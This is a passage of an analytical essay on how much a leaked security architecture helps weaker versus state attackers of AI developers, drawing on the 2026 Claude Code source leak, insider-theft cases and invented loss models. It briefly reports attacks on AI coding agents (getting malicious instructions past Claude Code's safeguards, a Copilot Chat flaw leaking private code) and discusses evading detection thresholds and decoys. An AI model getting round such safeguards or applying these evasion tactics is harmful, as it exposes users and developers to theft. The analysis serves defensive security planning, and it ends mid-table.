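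The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure but antivirus detections after it, and the two sets of records covered different periods and numbers of computers. They also chose flaws for which a working exploit already existed, which made a rapid rise more likely than for a typical flaw. They saw attacks within 30 days on 42 per cent of the other flaws disclosed in those years, but this figure leaves out flaws that no malware ever used.

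The records also do not identify the attackers. Some of the rise could come from attackers who were already using a flaw and no longer have a secret to protect. Attackers sometimes hurry even before disclosure. Those who broke into the security company RSA in 2011 sent their exploit to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares two ways of publishing a flaw. Under full disclosure, the person who finds it tells everyone at once. Under limited disclosure, the finder first tells the vendor or security companies so they can prepare repairs and other protection. In an article for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham explain that they used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack.

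Attacks began sooner and spread faster after full disclosure, and they reached a larger share of the possible targets. They also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Because attackers abandon a method when it stops working, Mitra and Ransbotham inferred that firms had also protected themselves faster. Full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people were reporting many flaws, which suggests that attackers take advantage of busy defenders.

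Publication may still make a difference even though the total was unchanged. Limited disclosure only delays publication, so the comparison measures how much a head start helps defenders, not how many attacks there would have been if the flaws had stayed secret. Like full disclosure, a leak gives the vendor no head start, but it does not tell the vendor what to repair.

Neither study covers leaked code or designs. At most, they indicate what may happen if somebody finds a flaw in leaked code and publishes it. They also concern software installed on many computers, whereas a leaked security architecture describes only one organisation. It would be wrong to apply the factor of 100,000, or even a small fraction of it, to either kind of leak.

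The studies show that many attackers copy what others have worked out. How much weaker attackers gain from a leak may therefore depend more on whether one capable reader publishes a method they can use than on how many people download the leak.

### What the Claude Code exposure added

Claude Code runs on the user's computer, where Anthropic's AI models direct it to edit files and run commands. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 through npm, a public registry for installing software. The release included a source map, a debugging file that links a compressed program to its original code. VentureBeat reported that anyone could use it to read about 512,000 lines of source code in 1,906 files.

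A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, pointed this out on X, and copies spread across GitHub within hours. Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The code did not include the model's weights. Days earlier, the company had accidentally made close to 3,000 other internal files public, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

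Anthropic could not make the code secret again. After it filed a copyright notice, GitHub briefly removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. This was more than Anthropic had intended, and it withdrew the notice for all but one repository. Meanwhile, programmers had used AI tools to rewrite the program in other languages.

Much of this material had been available since the product's launch. Savchenko, in *Claude Code's Source Didn't Leak. It Was Already Public for Years*, examined the program Anthropic normally ships, a single 13-megabyte file. Anthropic had minified it, shortening names and removing spaces to make the file smaller, but had not disguised its logic. Savchenko extracted about 148,000 pieces of readable text in under two seconds, including the instructions the program gives to the model. Claude explained the code when he gave it the minified file.

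Other people had done similar work before the leak. Savchenko cites a readable reconstruction that the programmer Geoffrey Huntley had published months earlier. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), outside developers had reverse-engineered the tool and received a takedown notice from Anthropic. A source map had also exposed an earlier version in February 2025.

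The 2026 exposure added the programmers' comments, notes about unfinished work, original file names and switches for features that Anthropic had not yet released. Some of the comments warned that certain patterns in the code had been exploitable in the past. Savchenko sells software that disguises code, so he has a commercial reason to say that minifying protects nothing, but he accepted that the added material was "real exposure". According to VentureBeat, the readable source mattered mainly because it saved attackers research effort.

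Weaker attackers already had the logic of most of Claude Code in a less convenient form. The leak saved them work and showed them what the programmers had been worried about.

One part of the leak, Claude Code's defence against distillation, was more like a security architecture. In distillation, a competitor collects a model's outputs and uses them to train its own model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Claude Code added descriptions of fake tools to its requests to spoil the data for anyone collecting it. Such decoys, like Swire's covered pit, lose much of their value once people know about them. But rival AI developers were best placed to benefit, and training a model takes considerable money and skill, so amateurs had little to gain from this part of the leak.

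### What researchers and criminals did with it

Within days of the leak, the security company Adversa AI reported a critical flaw in Claude Code: the program sometimes failed to enforce users' rules forbidding particular commands. IT Brief New Zealand says that the researchers examined the leaked source. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* also quotes a programmer's comment about the relevant code, and comments were among the things the leak added. The leak therefore probably helped Adversa, although a patient researcher could have studied the same logic in the shipped program.

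Researchers were also finding serious flaws before the March leak. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), published on 25 February, described flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a user's computer and steal access keys. The researchers had already reported these flaws to Anthropic. This is good evidence that outsiders did not need the March leak to find serious flaws. It does not show that they worked without any source code, because the version exposed in 2025 may still have been in circulation.

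Honest researchers studied this leak despite any fear of legal trouble. The security companies Adversa and Straiker both published their findings, and Straiker described how attackers might get malicious instructions past the program's safeguards. The code had come from Anthropic's own release, which may have made reading it seem safer than reading stolen files.

Security companies mostly agreed that the leak would help attackers, but none quoted in these reports described an attack that had used the code. Straiker said that attackers could now study how the program handles information instead of relying on trial and error. Underhill (2026) wrote in *Claude Code Leak Exposes AI Supply Chain Threats* that the leak made weaknesses easier to find, and quoted several company executives on the risks. These are reasonable opinions from people who sell security services, but nobody had measured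 the effect. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium was more restrained, telling SecurityWeek that the code was "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation".

The closest thing to an attack based on the code was a false alarm. Anthropic had apparently registered five public packages under names that appeared in the leaked files to keep attackers from using them, according to a later addition to a report by The Hacker News. The report had first described the registrations as attackers exploiting the leak. A researcher had warned that the packages' owner could later fill them with malware, which would reach people trying to build the leaked program.

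Some people who installed or updated Claude Code that morning may have received malware unrelated to the leak, so they should not be counted among the leak's victims. Hours before the source map appeared, attackers had put malicious versions of another package on npm, and installing or updating Claude Code could also install one of them.

Later information is scarce. OffSeq's *Caught in the Hook*, in a record dated 5 November 2026, covers one of the flaws that Donenfeld and Vanunu described. It lists the flaw as not known to be exploited and notes no public exploit code for it in the collections it checks. The flaw had been public for over a year. This shows that even a published flaw in a popular program may not lead to attacks that anyone notices, though it is not direct evidence about the leaked code. An attack based on the leak could also escape notice, because victims can't tell a flaw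 found by reading the source from one found in the shipped program.

Criminals did profit from the news of the leak. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports that within 24 hours they set up GitHub pages offering the "leaked" program. People who downloaded and ran it installed Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer. Zscaler, another security company, found and analysed the same bait.

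It was probably the same criminals who had been distributing malware since February under the names of more than 25 other products. Trend Micro concluded that they needed the leak's publicity, not the source code. It found 104 GitHub repositories with related names created within a week of the leak, but confirmed malware in only two.

Trend Micro later reported in *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* that the campaign was still active and had added another program for stealing data. The report lists at least 533 confirmed downloads of the latest malicious file. Some may have been by researchers, so the number of infected computers is unknown.

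This is the best documented gain to weaker attackers from the episode, and it did not depend on what the code contained. A false rumour of a leak might have worked almost as well. The victims were curious members of the public, so the episode is also weak evidence about how a leak helps criminals attack the company whose code leaked.

### Whether skill still holds weaker attackers back

Reading half a million lines of code used to take far more time and skill than most weaker attackers had, but AI models have made it easier. Savchenko needed only Claude to explain the minified program. SecurityWeek relays a report that a student, Sigrid Jin, and a collaborator, Yeachan Heo, recreated Claude Code in a few hours with ten AI agents. But these were capable programmers, and understanding or rewriting a program is easier than finding a flaw in it and building a reliable exploit.

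Models can also do some of that harder work. The search in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $20,000. With the budgets RAND assumes, a professional hacker (OC2) could pay for about half of one such search, and a criminal syndicate (OC3) could pay for about 50 if it spent its money on nothing else.

In April 2026, Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so access was a bigger obstacle than money. To get similar help, a weaker attacker would have to steal access, evade a commercial model's safeguards, or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer cannot cut off a user who misuses it. If open-weight models take longer to match the restricted ones, system owners have more time to fix the flaws that the restricted ones find.

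AI help makes a leak more valuable to weaker attackers by letting them make better use of published code, but it also lets them find flaws in the compiled program, so they need the source less. Which effect is larger depends on how good the help is and whether the attacker already has something to study. The table gives invented probabilities that a weaker attacker finds a usable weakness within a month.

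| Help from AI | Product anyone can install: before leak → after leak | Gain | Internal system: before leak → after leak | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% → 3% | 2 points | 0.5% → 1% | 0.5 points |
| Moderate | 20% → 50% | 30 points | 2% → 30% | 28 points |
| Very strong | 90% → 95% | 5 points | 5% → 80% | 75 points |

When anyone can install a product, a leak of its source code helps weaker attackers most if they have moderate help from AI. Without that help they cannot use the source, and with very strong help they hardly need it. Claude Code is such a product, and Savchenko read the shipped program easily, which suggests that the exposed source may already be losing some of its value.

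Outsiders have no copy of an internal system for a model to study, so better models help them relatively little until the design leaks. The value of the leak then keeps rising as models improve. The percentages are made up, but the pattern follows from assuming that a model is far more useful when it can read the design.

Premise 4 is therefore likely to become more accurate for security architectures and less accurate for widely sold software. But some attacks also require equipment or inside help, which a model cannot supply.

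## What strong attackers could already know about an AI developer

Under Swire's conditions, an AI developer's own defences count as a guarded site rather than mass-market software, because the company does not sell them or license them for review and can change them at any time. The cases from software vendors are therefore no reason to presume that a strong intelligence service already knows how a particular AI developer protects itself.

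Some prominent people in the industry have nevertheless said that spies are already inside the leading AI companies, or could be whenever they like.

### The claim in its holders' own terms

In March 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that Chinese penetration of American AI labs would be "trivially easy", for instance by bribing cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. He added, "My own assumption is that all such American AI labs are fully penetrated" (Fortune, 2024), and supposed that China was downloading their research and code every night. He thus claimed both that China could get this material and that it already had it, but he called the second claim an assumption and cited no case of it.

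According to Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, Andreessen was making a debating point against Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who had defended its decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen assumed for the sake of argument that AI was like atomic technology in 1943, and concluded that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately. He then made clear that he did not want nationalisation and meant to expose the folly of closed development. Elon Musk, who joined the exchange, said only that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property, which repeats premise 1.

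Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a more careful version of this argument in his July 2024 open letter on why Meta releases its models' weights. He wrote that America's adversaries are great at espionage, that a model that fits on a thumb drive is relatively easy to steal, and that most technology companies are far from working in a way that would make theft harder. He expected that if everyone kept their models closed, a few large companies and the adversaries would have the best ones, while start-ups and universities went without. Zuckerberg thus applied the argument about leaks to release policy. If strong attackers will get the weights anyway, publishing them mainly adds weaker users, and he wanted those users to have access.

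He became less sure about the last part. A year later he said that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks from superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Such care makes sense only if keeping a model closed keeps it from somebody. Meta has not given up on openness, and *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) covers a further release in August 2026.

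Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz gave a different reason. According to the summary of his interview in a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), hopes of secrecy at Google and OpenAI were "always a delusion" because so many of their staff are Chinese. But their nationality is not evidence that any of them has passed on secrets. All three men were also arguing for open models, and that case is easier to make if AI developers can't keep secrets.

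Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, starts from a similar premise but recommends the opposite: locking down the labs, eventually with the government's help. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he quotes Andreessen's remark with approval and writes that the labs are handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He says that thousands of people have access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks, that they talk at parties in San Francisco, and that passers-by can look through the office windows.

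Aschenbrenner can hold both views because he doesn't think the theft is complete. The discoveries he cares about most were still to come, and he predicted that the labs would leak them within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. In terms of the earlier formula, he puts the chance of success very high but thinks a full-scale attempt is still to come, because China has probably not yet grasped how important advanced AI will be. A security expert had told him that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably take the weights if that were its first priority. He still warned against fatalism, and pointed to trading firms that keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

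Andreessen was talking about research and code, Zuckerberg about finished models, and Aschenbrenner about weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical discoveries behind new models. None of them was talking about defences. A thief needs to learn only enough about a company's defences to get past them. An intruder who really did download everything every night for a year would know a great deal about those defences, but one who bribed a cleaner once would know only that one laptop was unguarded.

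### Intrusions and insiders on the public record

In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work, and stole details of the company's technology. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, relays the New York Times' report that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, the police. The Times broke the story in July 2024.

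Verdict adds that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, the case strengthens premise 1, since a service with far more resources could presumably have done the same. It also counts against premise 4, because a weaker attacker got confidential material without waiting for a leak. But the public has only the executives' belief to rely on, and a state service would have tried to look like a lone hacker. The forum was for research. Staff may also have mentioned access rules or security complaints there, but there is no report that they did.

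Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, so he did not have to break in to take its secrets. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he took thousands of pages of confidential information about AI. According to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026), the pages covered Google's own AI chips, its graphics processors and its networking cards. They described hardware for training and running models, not how Google protects those models.

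Accounts differ on whom he was working for. *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, says he stole for the Chinese government, whereas Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes a man who wanted to build a start-up in China. The verdict does not settle this, because American law requires only that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A jury can therefore convict without deciding whether an intelligence service ever saw the files.

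Aschenbrenner called the Ding case "probably just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but one conviction isn't enough to estimate how many thefts have gone unnoticed. Newer cases may be scarce because thefts can take a long time to become public. Ding took the files in 2022 and 2023, prosecutors charged him in 2024, and the trial ended in 2026. OpenAI's intrusion stayed out of the news for more than a year. A theft from an AI developer in 2025 or 2026 could easily stay hidden for some time, as the BRICKSTORM intrusions did. The better-known exposures of 2026, both at Anthropic, were accidents.

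Good public evidence shows that outsiders and employees can take research material from leading AI developers. No intelligence service is publicly known to have taken the design of a developer's defences. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, since thefts can stay hidden, but the evidence for Andreessen's assumption is no stronger.

### How a strong service learns a network

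In a public talk in January 2016, Rob Joyce, who then ran the NSA's hacking unit, said his operators succeeded by taking the time to know a network better than the people who designed and defended it. They found out which technology was actually running, which could differ from what the owners meant to use. On a large network, they usually got in through patience and stolen credentials, without needing a zero-day.

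He divided an intrusion into stages. The operators study the target, get a first foothold, make sure they can return, install their tools, move through the network towards what they want and take it. Much of their learning happens after the foothold, when they look around and find things that appear in no plan, such as a forgotten old server or a contractor's account that still works.

Premise 3 looks strong for a service that has already gone through these stages. It would know how the network is actually set up, and would learn from a leaked design document mainly how the owners wanted it to be. Comparing the two could still be useful, since every difference marks a control that someone trusts but that may not work.

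Joyce's account does not suggest that an intelligence service already knows a network it has not begun to work on. His NSA operators learned each network by spending weeks or months on it, and they had to start again with the next one. A leak would save a service part of that work, and that part is risky because intruders make mistakes while they are still learning a network. Joyce said that operators dread a separate device that records all of a network's traffic, if someone competent reads the records. An intruder who knew beforehand where such a device was could plan around it.

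This was one official's description of his own unit. He gave no figures, and he wanted to alarm his audience into better security habits. His account agrees with what investigators found in the Microsoft and BRICKSTORM cases, where the intruders searched code for secrets and read administrators' mail.

### Staff and former staff

A service can also learn about a network from someone who works on it. In RAND's 2026 study of how to protect research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways of stealing them and asked 20 specialists which were feasible for attackers at each level, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (top-priority state operations). The specialists answered yes or no for each method, and RAND converted the totals to a five-point scale. Human-source threats scored as highly feasible at every level.

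The study singles out several methods that even amateurs can use, including deceiving staff and exploiting what former employees know. These methods take little skill and work mainly because defenders are careless. If a lone hacker can find a former employee willing to talk, some weaker attackers have prior knowledge too. This weakens the idea that only states have insiders, on which the argument about leaks partly depends.

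Other human methods take much more time and money. An intelligence service can train a promising candidate for years before he applies for a job, or set up a false supplier to win the company's trust. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect mainly OC4 and OC5 attackers to run such fronts. These methods matter for learning a company's security architecture, because few employees understand all of it. A state can work out which engineer sets the alarms and spend two years getting to know her, while a criminal has to rely on whoever is indiscreet or aggrieved.

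The ratings are opinions, and only three of the 20 specialists had expertise in attacks through people. They also concern what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better, so applying them to the design of a developer's defences is an inference. The table uses Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' six properties of an insight to show how far that inference seems reasonable. The right-hand column is inferred.

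| Property | Algorithmic insight | Security architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Sometimes a few sentences | The outline fits into a conversation, but the settings do not |
| Who needs access | Often researchers, engineers and IT staff | Everyone meets some of the controls, and few people know them all |
| Where it is | Code, documents, messages, memory | The same places, and the live machines |
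| What outsiders can observe | Sometimes a good deal, from a model's answers and speed | Login pages and guards, but not alarms |
| Use elsewhere | Often works for other companies' models | Little use against another company |
| How long it stays valuable | Weeks to years | Until the owner changes the controls |

The first three rows support the inference. An employee can remember the outline of a defence, just as they can a research idea, and reveal it over dinner without noticing. Visitors can sometimes learn sensitive information just by looking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2016 experiments at 46 companies in eight countries, in which friendly hackers obtained sensitive information by sight in 91 per cent of attempts, about half of them in under 15 minutes.

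The last two rows count against it. A rival company will pay a researcher well for a technique, but it has no use for the details of his old employer's alarms unless it means to break in, so fewer people have a motive to ask about them. Unlike a research result, what a former employee knows about defences also goes out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that a company changes a random 2 per cent of its security settings each week. A year after leaving, an engineer would still be right about 0.98⁵², or 35 per cent, of them. In practice companies change some settings constantly and leave others alone for years, so he would be wrong about most passwords but right about the layout of the network, which takes longest to replace.

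### Contractors, suppliers and evaluators

Other companies know much of what a developer's security staff know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name cloud providers, makers of collaboration tools, security firms with access to the code, and consultants. Each sees a different part. A cloud provider knows which machines a customer runs and how they connect, while a company that sells monitoring software may know what its customers watch for. Some of F5's customers had details of their security architecture exposed through F5, without being attacked themselves.

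Intelligence services have long reached their targets through their supply chains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the planners of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, first attacked five suppliers, and that the intruders at the US Office of Personnel Management used credentials stolen from a subcontractor. They also cite a 2015 report that the NSA had intercepted network equipment on its way to Syria's state telecommunications company, altered it and sent it on. A service that has altered a device in this way can watch the network's defences from the day the customer plugs it in.

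Premise 2 is more plausible for an AI developer than the lack of public cases suggests, because attackers may learn about the developer through its suppliers. An intelligence service that steals data from one cloud or software company may learn something about hundreds of customers, including some the service has never thought of attacking. However, it may not have examined what it took. If files about an AI developer's network sit unread among a million others, the service has them but doesn't yet know what they contain.

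Software supply chains are also open to weaker attackers. The specialists rated methods such as poisoning open-source components highly for attackers at every level, but thought tampering with hardware was much harder for amateurs and lone professionals. AI coding assistants add another route, because an assistant that can read all of a company's code may repeat restricted parts to someone who isn't allowed to see them. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat, that let an attacker extract code and access keys from private repositories. Many engineers keep their security configuration in the same repositories, where it would be just as exposed.

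Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, mostly need access to a model, not to the network around it. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) mentions one such test, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack that the UK AI Security Institute had devised. Evaluators who only question a model through an account learn little about the developer's defences. Those who work inside the company or assess its security may learn as much as a senior employee, and they take that knowledge back to an organisation that may be easier to break into.

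### What developers publish and what they tell governments

Some of the architecture is already public, though scattered across many sources. Job advertisements for security engineers usually name the products and cloud services applicants should know, and employees list the same products in their online profiles. Someone who collected these for a few years could draw up a fair inventory of a developer's tools. This costs almost nothing, so an OC1 attacker can do it as well as a state can. As with ArcSight, though, a product's name does not reveal how an organization has set it up.

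An attacker could learn little from published safety frameworks. Aschenbrenner cites Google DeepMind's, in which the company set out security levels from 0 to 4 and acknowledged that it was then at level 0. That may have encouraged an attacker, but it would not have helped one choose a way in. Industry guidance is just as general. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large AI developers, told Congress in June 2026 that securing frontier AI relies on practices common to all cyber security, such as layered defences, access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring. A strong attacker could have assumed all of these without his testimony. RAND's reports are more specific. They list the controls that a company would need at each of five levels of protection, so a developer that announces which level it has reached also tells attackers roughly which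 controls to expect.

Developers share more detail in private. The Forum runs a confidential channel for its members to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, and many developers have voluntary arrangements with the US government. Meserole asked for clearer rules on how agencies treat sensitive information that companies volunteer, including when it might become public. His request suggests that companies are unsure whether this information will stay secret.

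Developers have less choice in Europe, where the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, and it can require developers to supply information about their security practices. How much an intruder could learn from an answer depends on the question. A diagram showing where the weights are and who can approve a transfer would be very valuable, but a statement that the company restricts access to its weights is of little use.

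A regulator that asked AI developers for diagrams of their defences would also hold several companies' diagrams at once. Governments have lost such files before. Intruders who breached the US Office of Personnel Management took some 22 million records about people with security clearances, which the government had collected to protect its secrets. An intelligence service that wanted to compare the defences of every leading AI developer might find it easier to breach the regulator than to breach each company.

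## How much an AI developer loses, part by part

Step 5 of the argument is that an AI developer loses little against its strongest adversaries when its security architecture becomes public. Those adversaries may well know the architecture already, but the loss could still be large, because even a small remaining chance of a very damaging theft can outweigh many minor break-ins. The loss also depends on which part of the architecture leaks, since a developer can change a password within an hour but cannot replace a building that quickly.

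### A simple model of the loss

The following model is a home-made aid to the argument and does not come from the literature. For each tier of attackers, the added expected loss in a year is

n(1 − k)(q₁ − q₀)D,

where n is the number of attempts a year, k is the chance that an attacker in the tier already has the material, q₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the material, q₁ is the chance that it succeeds with it, and D is the damage from one success. The factor (1 − k) leaves out attackers who learn nothing from the leak, and (q₁ − q₀) measures how much the material helps the rest.

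All the inputs in this example are invented.

| | Strong attackers | Weaker attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year, n | 2 | 500 |
| Chance of already having the material, k | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Chance of success without it, q₀ | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of success with it, q₁ | 0.15 | 0.0005 |
| Damage from one success, D | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Extra successes a year | 0.03 | 0.196 |
| Added expected loss a year | $300 million | $3.92 million |

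On these numbers, the leak gives weaker attackers one extra success about every five years and strong attackers one about every 33 years, but strong attackers cause nearly 99 per cent of the added loss. The usual conclusion that exposure mainly helps weaker attackers can therefore be true of the number of break-ins without being true of the harm.

A k of 0.7 already favors the argument, since the earlier illustration put the chance that a service holds a full and current copy at 0.45, even for a company among its highest priorities. With k at 0.45, the strong attackers' added loss would be $550 million. That loss would fall below the weaker attackers' $3.92 million only if k exceeded about 0.996. The developer would need to be almost certain that every strong attacker likely to try already had the material, and no public evidence comes close to supporting that for any AI developer.

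If q₁ equals q₀ for strong attackers, the loss is zero whatever k is. A better defense of step 5 would argue that the two are equal, for example by claiming that a strong attacker will map the network itself once inside and needs no help from documents. That claim is more plausible for some parts of an architecture than others.

The example's result depends heavily on what weaker attackers can steal. It assumes they steal things worth $20 million, such as customer records. Suppose instead that a criminal group could take the model weights and cause $10 billion of damage by selling or publishing them. If the leak raised the chance of this by just one in 16,000 per attempt, weaker attackers would add about as much expected loss as strong ones. Nobody can estimate a probability that small with any confidence, so we can't conclude from this example that strong attackers matter more.

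The calculation also holds the number of attempts fixed, although a leaked design could make attackers more willing to try. Each extra attempt adds q₁D to the expected loss. Another 500 weak attempts would add $5 million, but one more operation by a strong service would add $1.5 billion, five times the original figure. A leak could therefore do more harm by persuading one hesitant service to attack than by helping all the services that had already decided to.

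### What the defender gains

The developer can offset these losses with any gains from review and repair. Suppose it replaces every important part of the leaked design within three months. The added loss from strong attackers then lasts only a quarter of the year and comes to $75 million. Suppose also that the review finds old weaknesses, and that fixing them lowers a strong attempt's chance of success from 10 to 9 per cent for the other nine months. This saves 2 × 0.75 × 0.01 × $10 billion, or $150 million. With these figures, which are also invented, the developer ends up $75 million ahead before paying for the work.

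This is a real possibility, but the developer could have commissioned the same review without a leak. Only repairs it would not otherwise have made count as a benefit of the leak. The calculation also assumes that the danger ends when the repairs are finished. But repairs that keep new intruders out do not remove those already inside, and an intruder who gets in during the first week may still be there a year later, as the BRICKSTORM intruders often were.

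Outsiders are less likely to help fix a network than a program. A researcher who finds a possible flaw in leaked source code can test it on a copy, but testing a developer's live network without permission is usually a crime. So the developer's staff and the people it hires have to make most of the repairs.

### Who can use what leaks

The difference between q₁ and q₀ depends on the reader as much as on the document. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar point about algorithmic insights in their study of research secrets. A thief can run a model as soon as he has its weights. A stolen training method doesn't give him a model, but he can apply it to one generation of models after another if he has the computing power, data and engineers. If he lacks these, he can still sell the method to someone who has them.

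Someone who had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback before it was published, for example, would have gained a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. The thief would have had no working system, but could have used the method to make every later language model of their own more useful. The gains from such methods are large. By one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But not every insight favours rich attackers, because some methods for improving a finished model are cheap enough for a small team to apply to models that anyone can download.

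Most of a security architecture is likewise worth more to a capable reader, though here that means someone who can run an intrusion, not someone who can train a model. A map of the internal network is of little use to someone who cannot get past the login page. Secret material, such as keys, is the exception. It resembles stolen weights because a working key gives access to anyone who has it.

The table shows who gains from each part and how long a competent company might take to replace it. The times are rough judgements.

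| Part | Who gains most | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | Hardly anyone | No need to replace them |
| Choice of controls | Attackers with exploits for many products | Months |
| Network layout | Strong attackers and skilled criminal groups | Months, or years where buildings are involved |
| Suppliers | Strong attackers | Months to years |
| Staff roles | Weaker attackers who use deception, and services that recruit agents | Days for permissions, but the staff stay the same |
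| Detection rules | Intruders already inside, and dishonest employees | Days for a rule, months for a blind spot |
| Decoys | Intruders already inside, if the leak identifies the decoys | Days |
| Unfixed flaws | Everyone, especially weaker attackers | Days to months |
| Secret material | Whoever acts first | Hours to days |

An attacker learns little from a leak of general principles, such as layered defences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers may already have many of the basic controls that RAND suggests, and an attacker loses little by assuming that they do. For these principles, q₁ is almost equal to q₀ in every tier, and step 5 holds.

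The choice of controls is more useful to an attacker, although job advertisements reveal some of it. An intelligence service with exploits for twenty products can see which ones to prepare without probing the network. Weaker attackers gain mainly when somebody publishes a flaw in a product on the list, because they know the company runs it and can attack before the company installs the patch. The company can give them less time by patching quickly, which is much cheaper than changing products.

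Network layout covers where the weights are, which machines can reach them and who has to approve a transfer. A leaked layout shortens the risky stage in which an intruder explores the network, so it probably helps strong attackers more than any other part except the detection rules. The layout is also slow to change. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day want protection against states to start planning now for physical infrastructure, staff vetting and supply-chain checks, because these could take years to fully implement.

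A list of a developer's suppliers shows an attacker which other companies to break into. Strong attackers have more ways to use such a list, although a criminal group could also use it to find the contractor with the weakest defences. A developer can replace a small software supplier in months, but it may have no practical alternative to its cloud provider or chip supplier, in which case it can only check more carefully what they deliver.

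Staff roles are the part of a leak that may help weaker attackers as much as strong ones, relative to their skill. Someone who knows which employee resets passwords and what the request form looks like can write a convincing false request without technical knowledge. An intelligence service can use the same information to choose whom to recruit. The developer can't replace its employees, but it can require two people to approve any sensitive action, so an attacker who knows one of them still has to deceive or recruit the other.

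Detection rules set out which actions raise an alarm. Swire and Pavlovic both expected secrecy to protect surveillance longer than other defences. An intruder who knows that an alarm sounds when someone copies more than 50 gigabytes in a day can copy 40. Dishonest employees gain even more, because they already have access and only need to know what would expose them. The security team can lower the limit to 30 gigabytes in an afternoon. But the documents may also reveal that nobody monitors a certain group of machines, and the team would have to buy, install and tune new equipment to fix that.

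A list of unfixed flaws, like the one stolen from F5, helps weaker attackers most relative to what they could do before, but strong attackers also gain, since much of the list may be new to them. Secret material, such as keys, is the most urgent loss and usually the shortest-lived, because the owner can replace it. To do so, however, the owner has to know everywhere it has used a key, and a forgotten copy in an old backup system can stay valid for years.

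A leak of the whole architecture is worse than these separate losses added together, because an intrusion has several stages and the parts help with different ones. Suppose an attacker must get in, find the weights and remain unnoticed, with a 50 per cent chance at each stage. The overall chance of success is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. A leak that raises one of these chances to 80 per cent raises the overall chance to 20 per cent, a gain of 7.5 points. A leak that raises all three to 80 per cent raises the overall chance to 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent. That is a gain of 38.7 points, compared with 22.5 points for three separate gains added together.

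This is a reason to keep the documents apart. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation, which limits each person and system to part of the information, the central principle for protecting research secrets. It should work for a security architecture too, since no single mistake would then expose every stage. But engineers who can see only their own part may not notice a gap between two controls.

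### What happens when attackers know about decoys

Decoys are fake machines, files or accounts that honest users have no reason to touch, so any contact with one is a warning. The best experiment on whether decoys still work once attackers know about them suggests that it depends on exactly what the attackers know.

In the experiment, whose design appeared in *The Tularosa Study* (2019), professional penetration testers attacked a simulated company network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 of them. Each tester worked alone for a day on an identical copy of the network, which contained 50 real machines. The testers played a group that already had a foothold and wanted to learn as much as possible without jeopardising later operations. For some testers, the network also contained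 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines would but resisted every exploit. Some testers read a warning that "there may be deception on the network."

One measure of progress was how often the testers launched EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, against real machines. The researchers later ran the recorded traffic through a detection program and counted the alerts these attacks produced.

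| Network | Testers | Average number of alerts |
|---|---|---|
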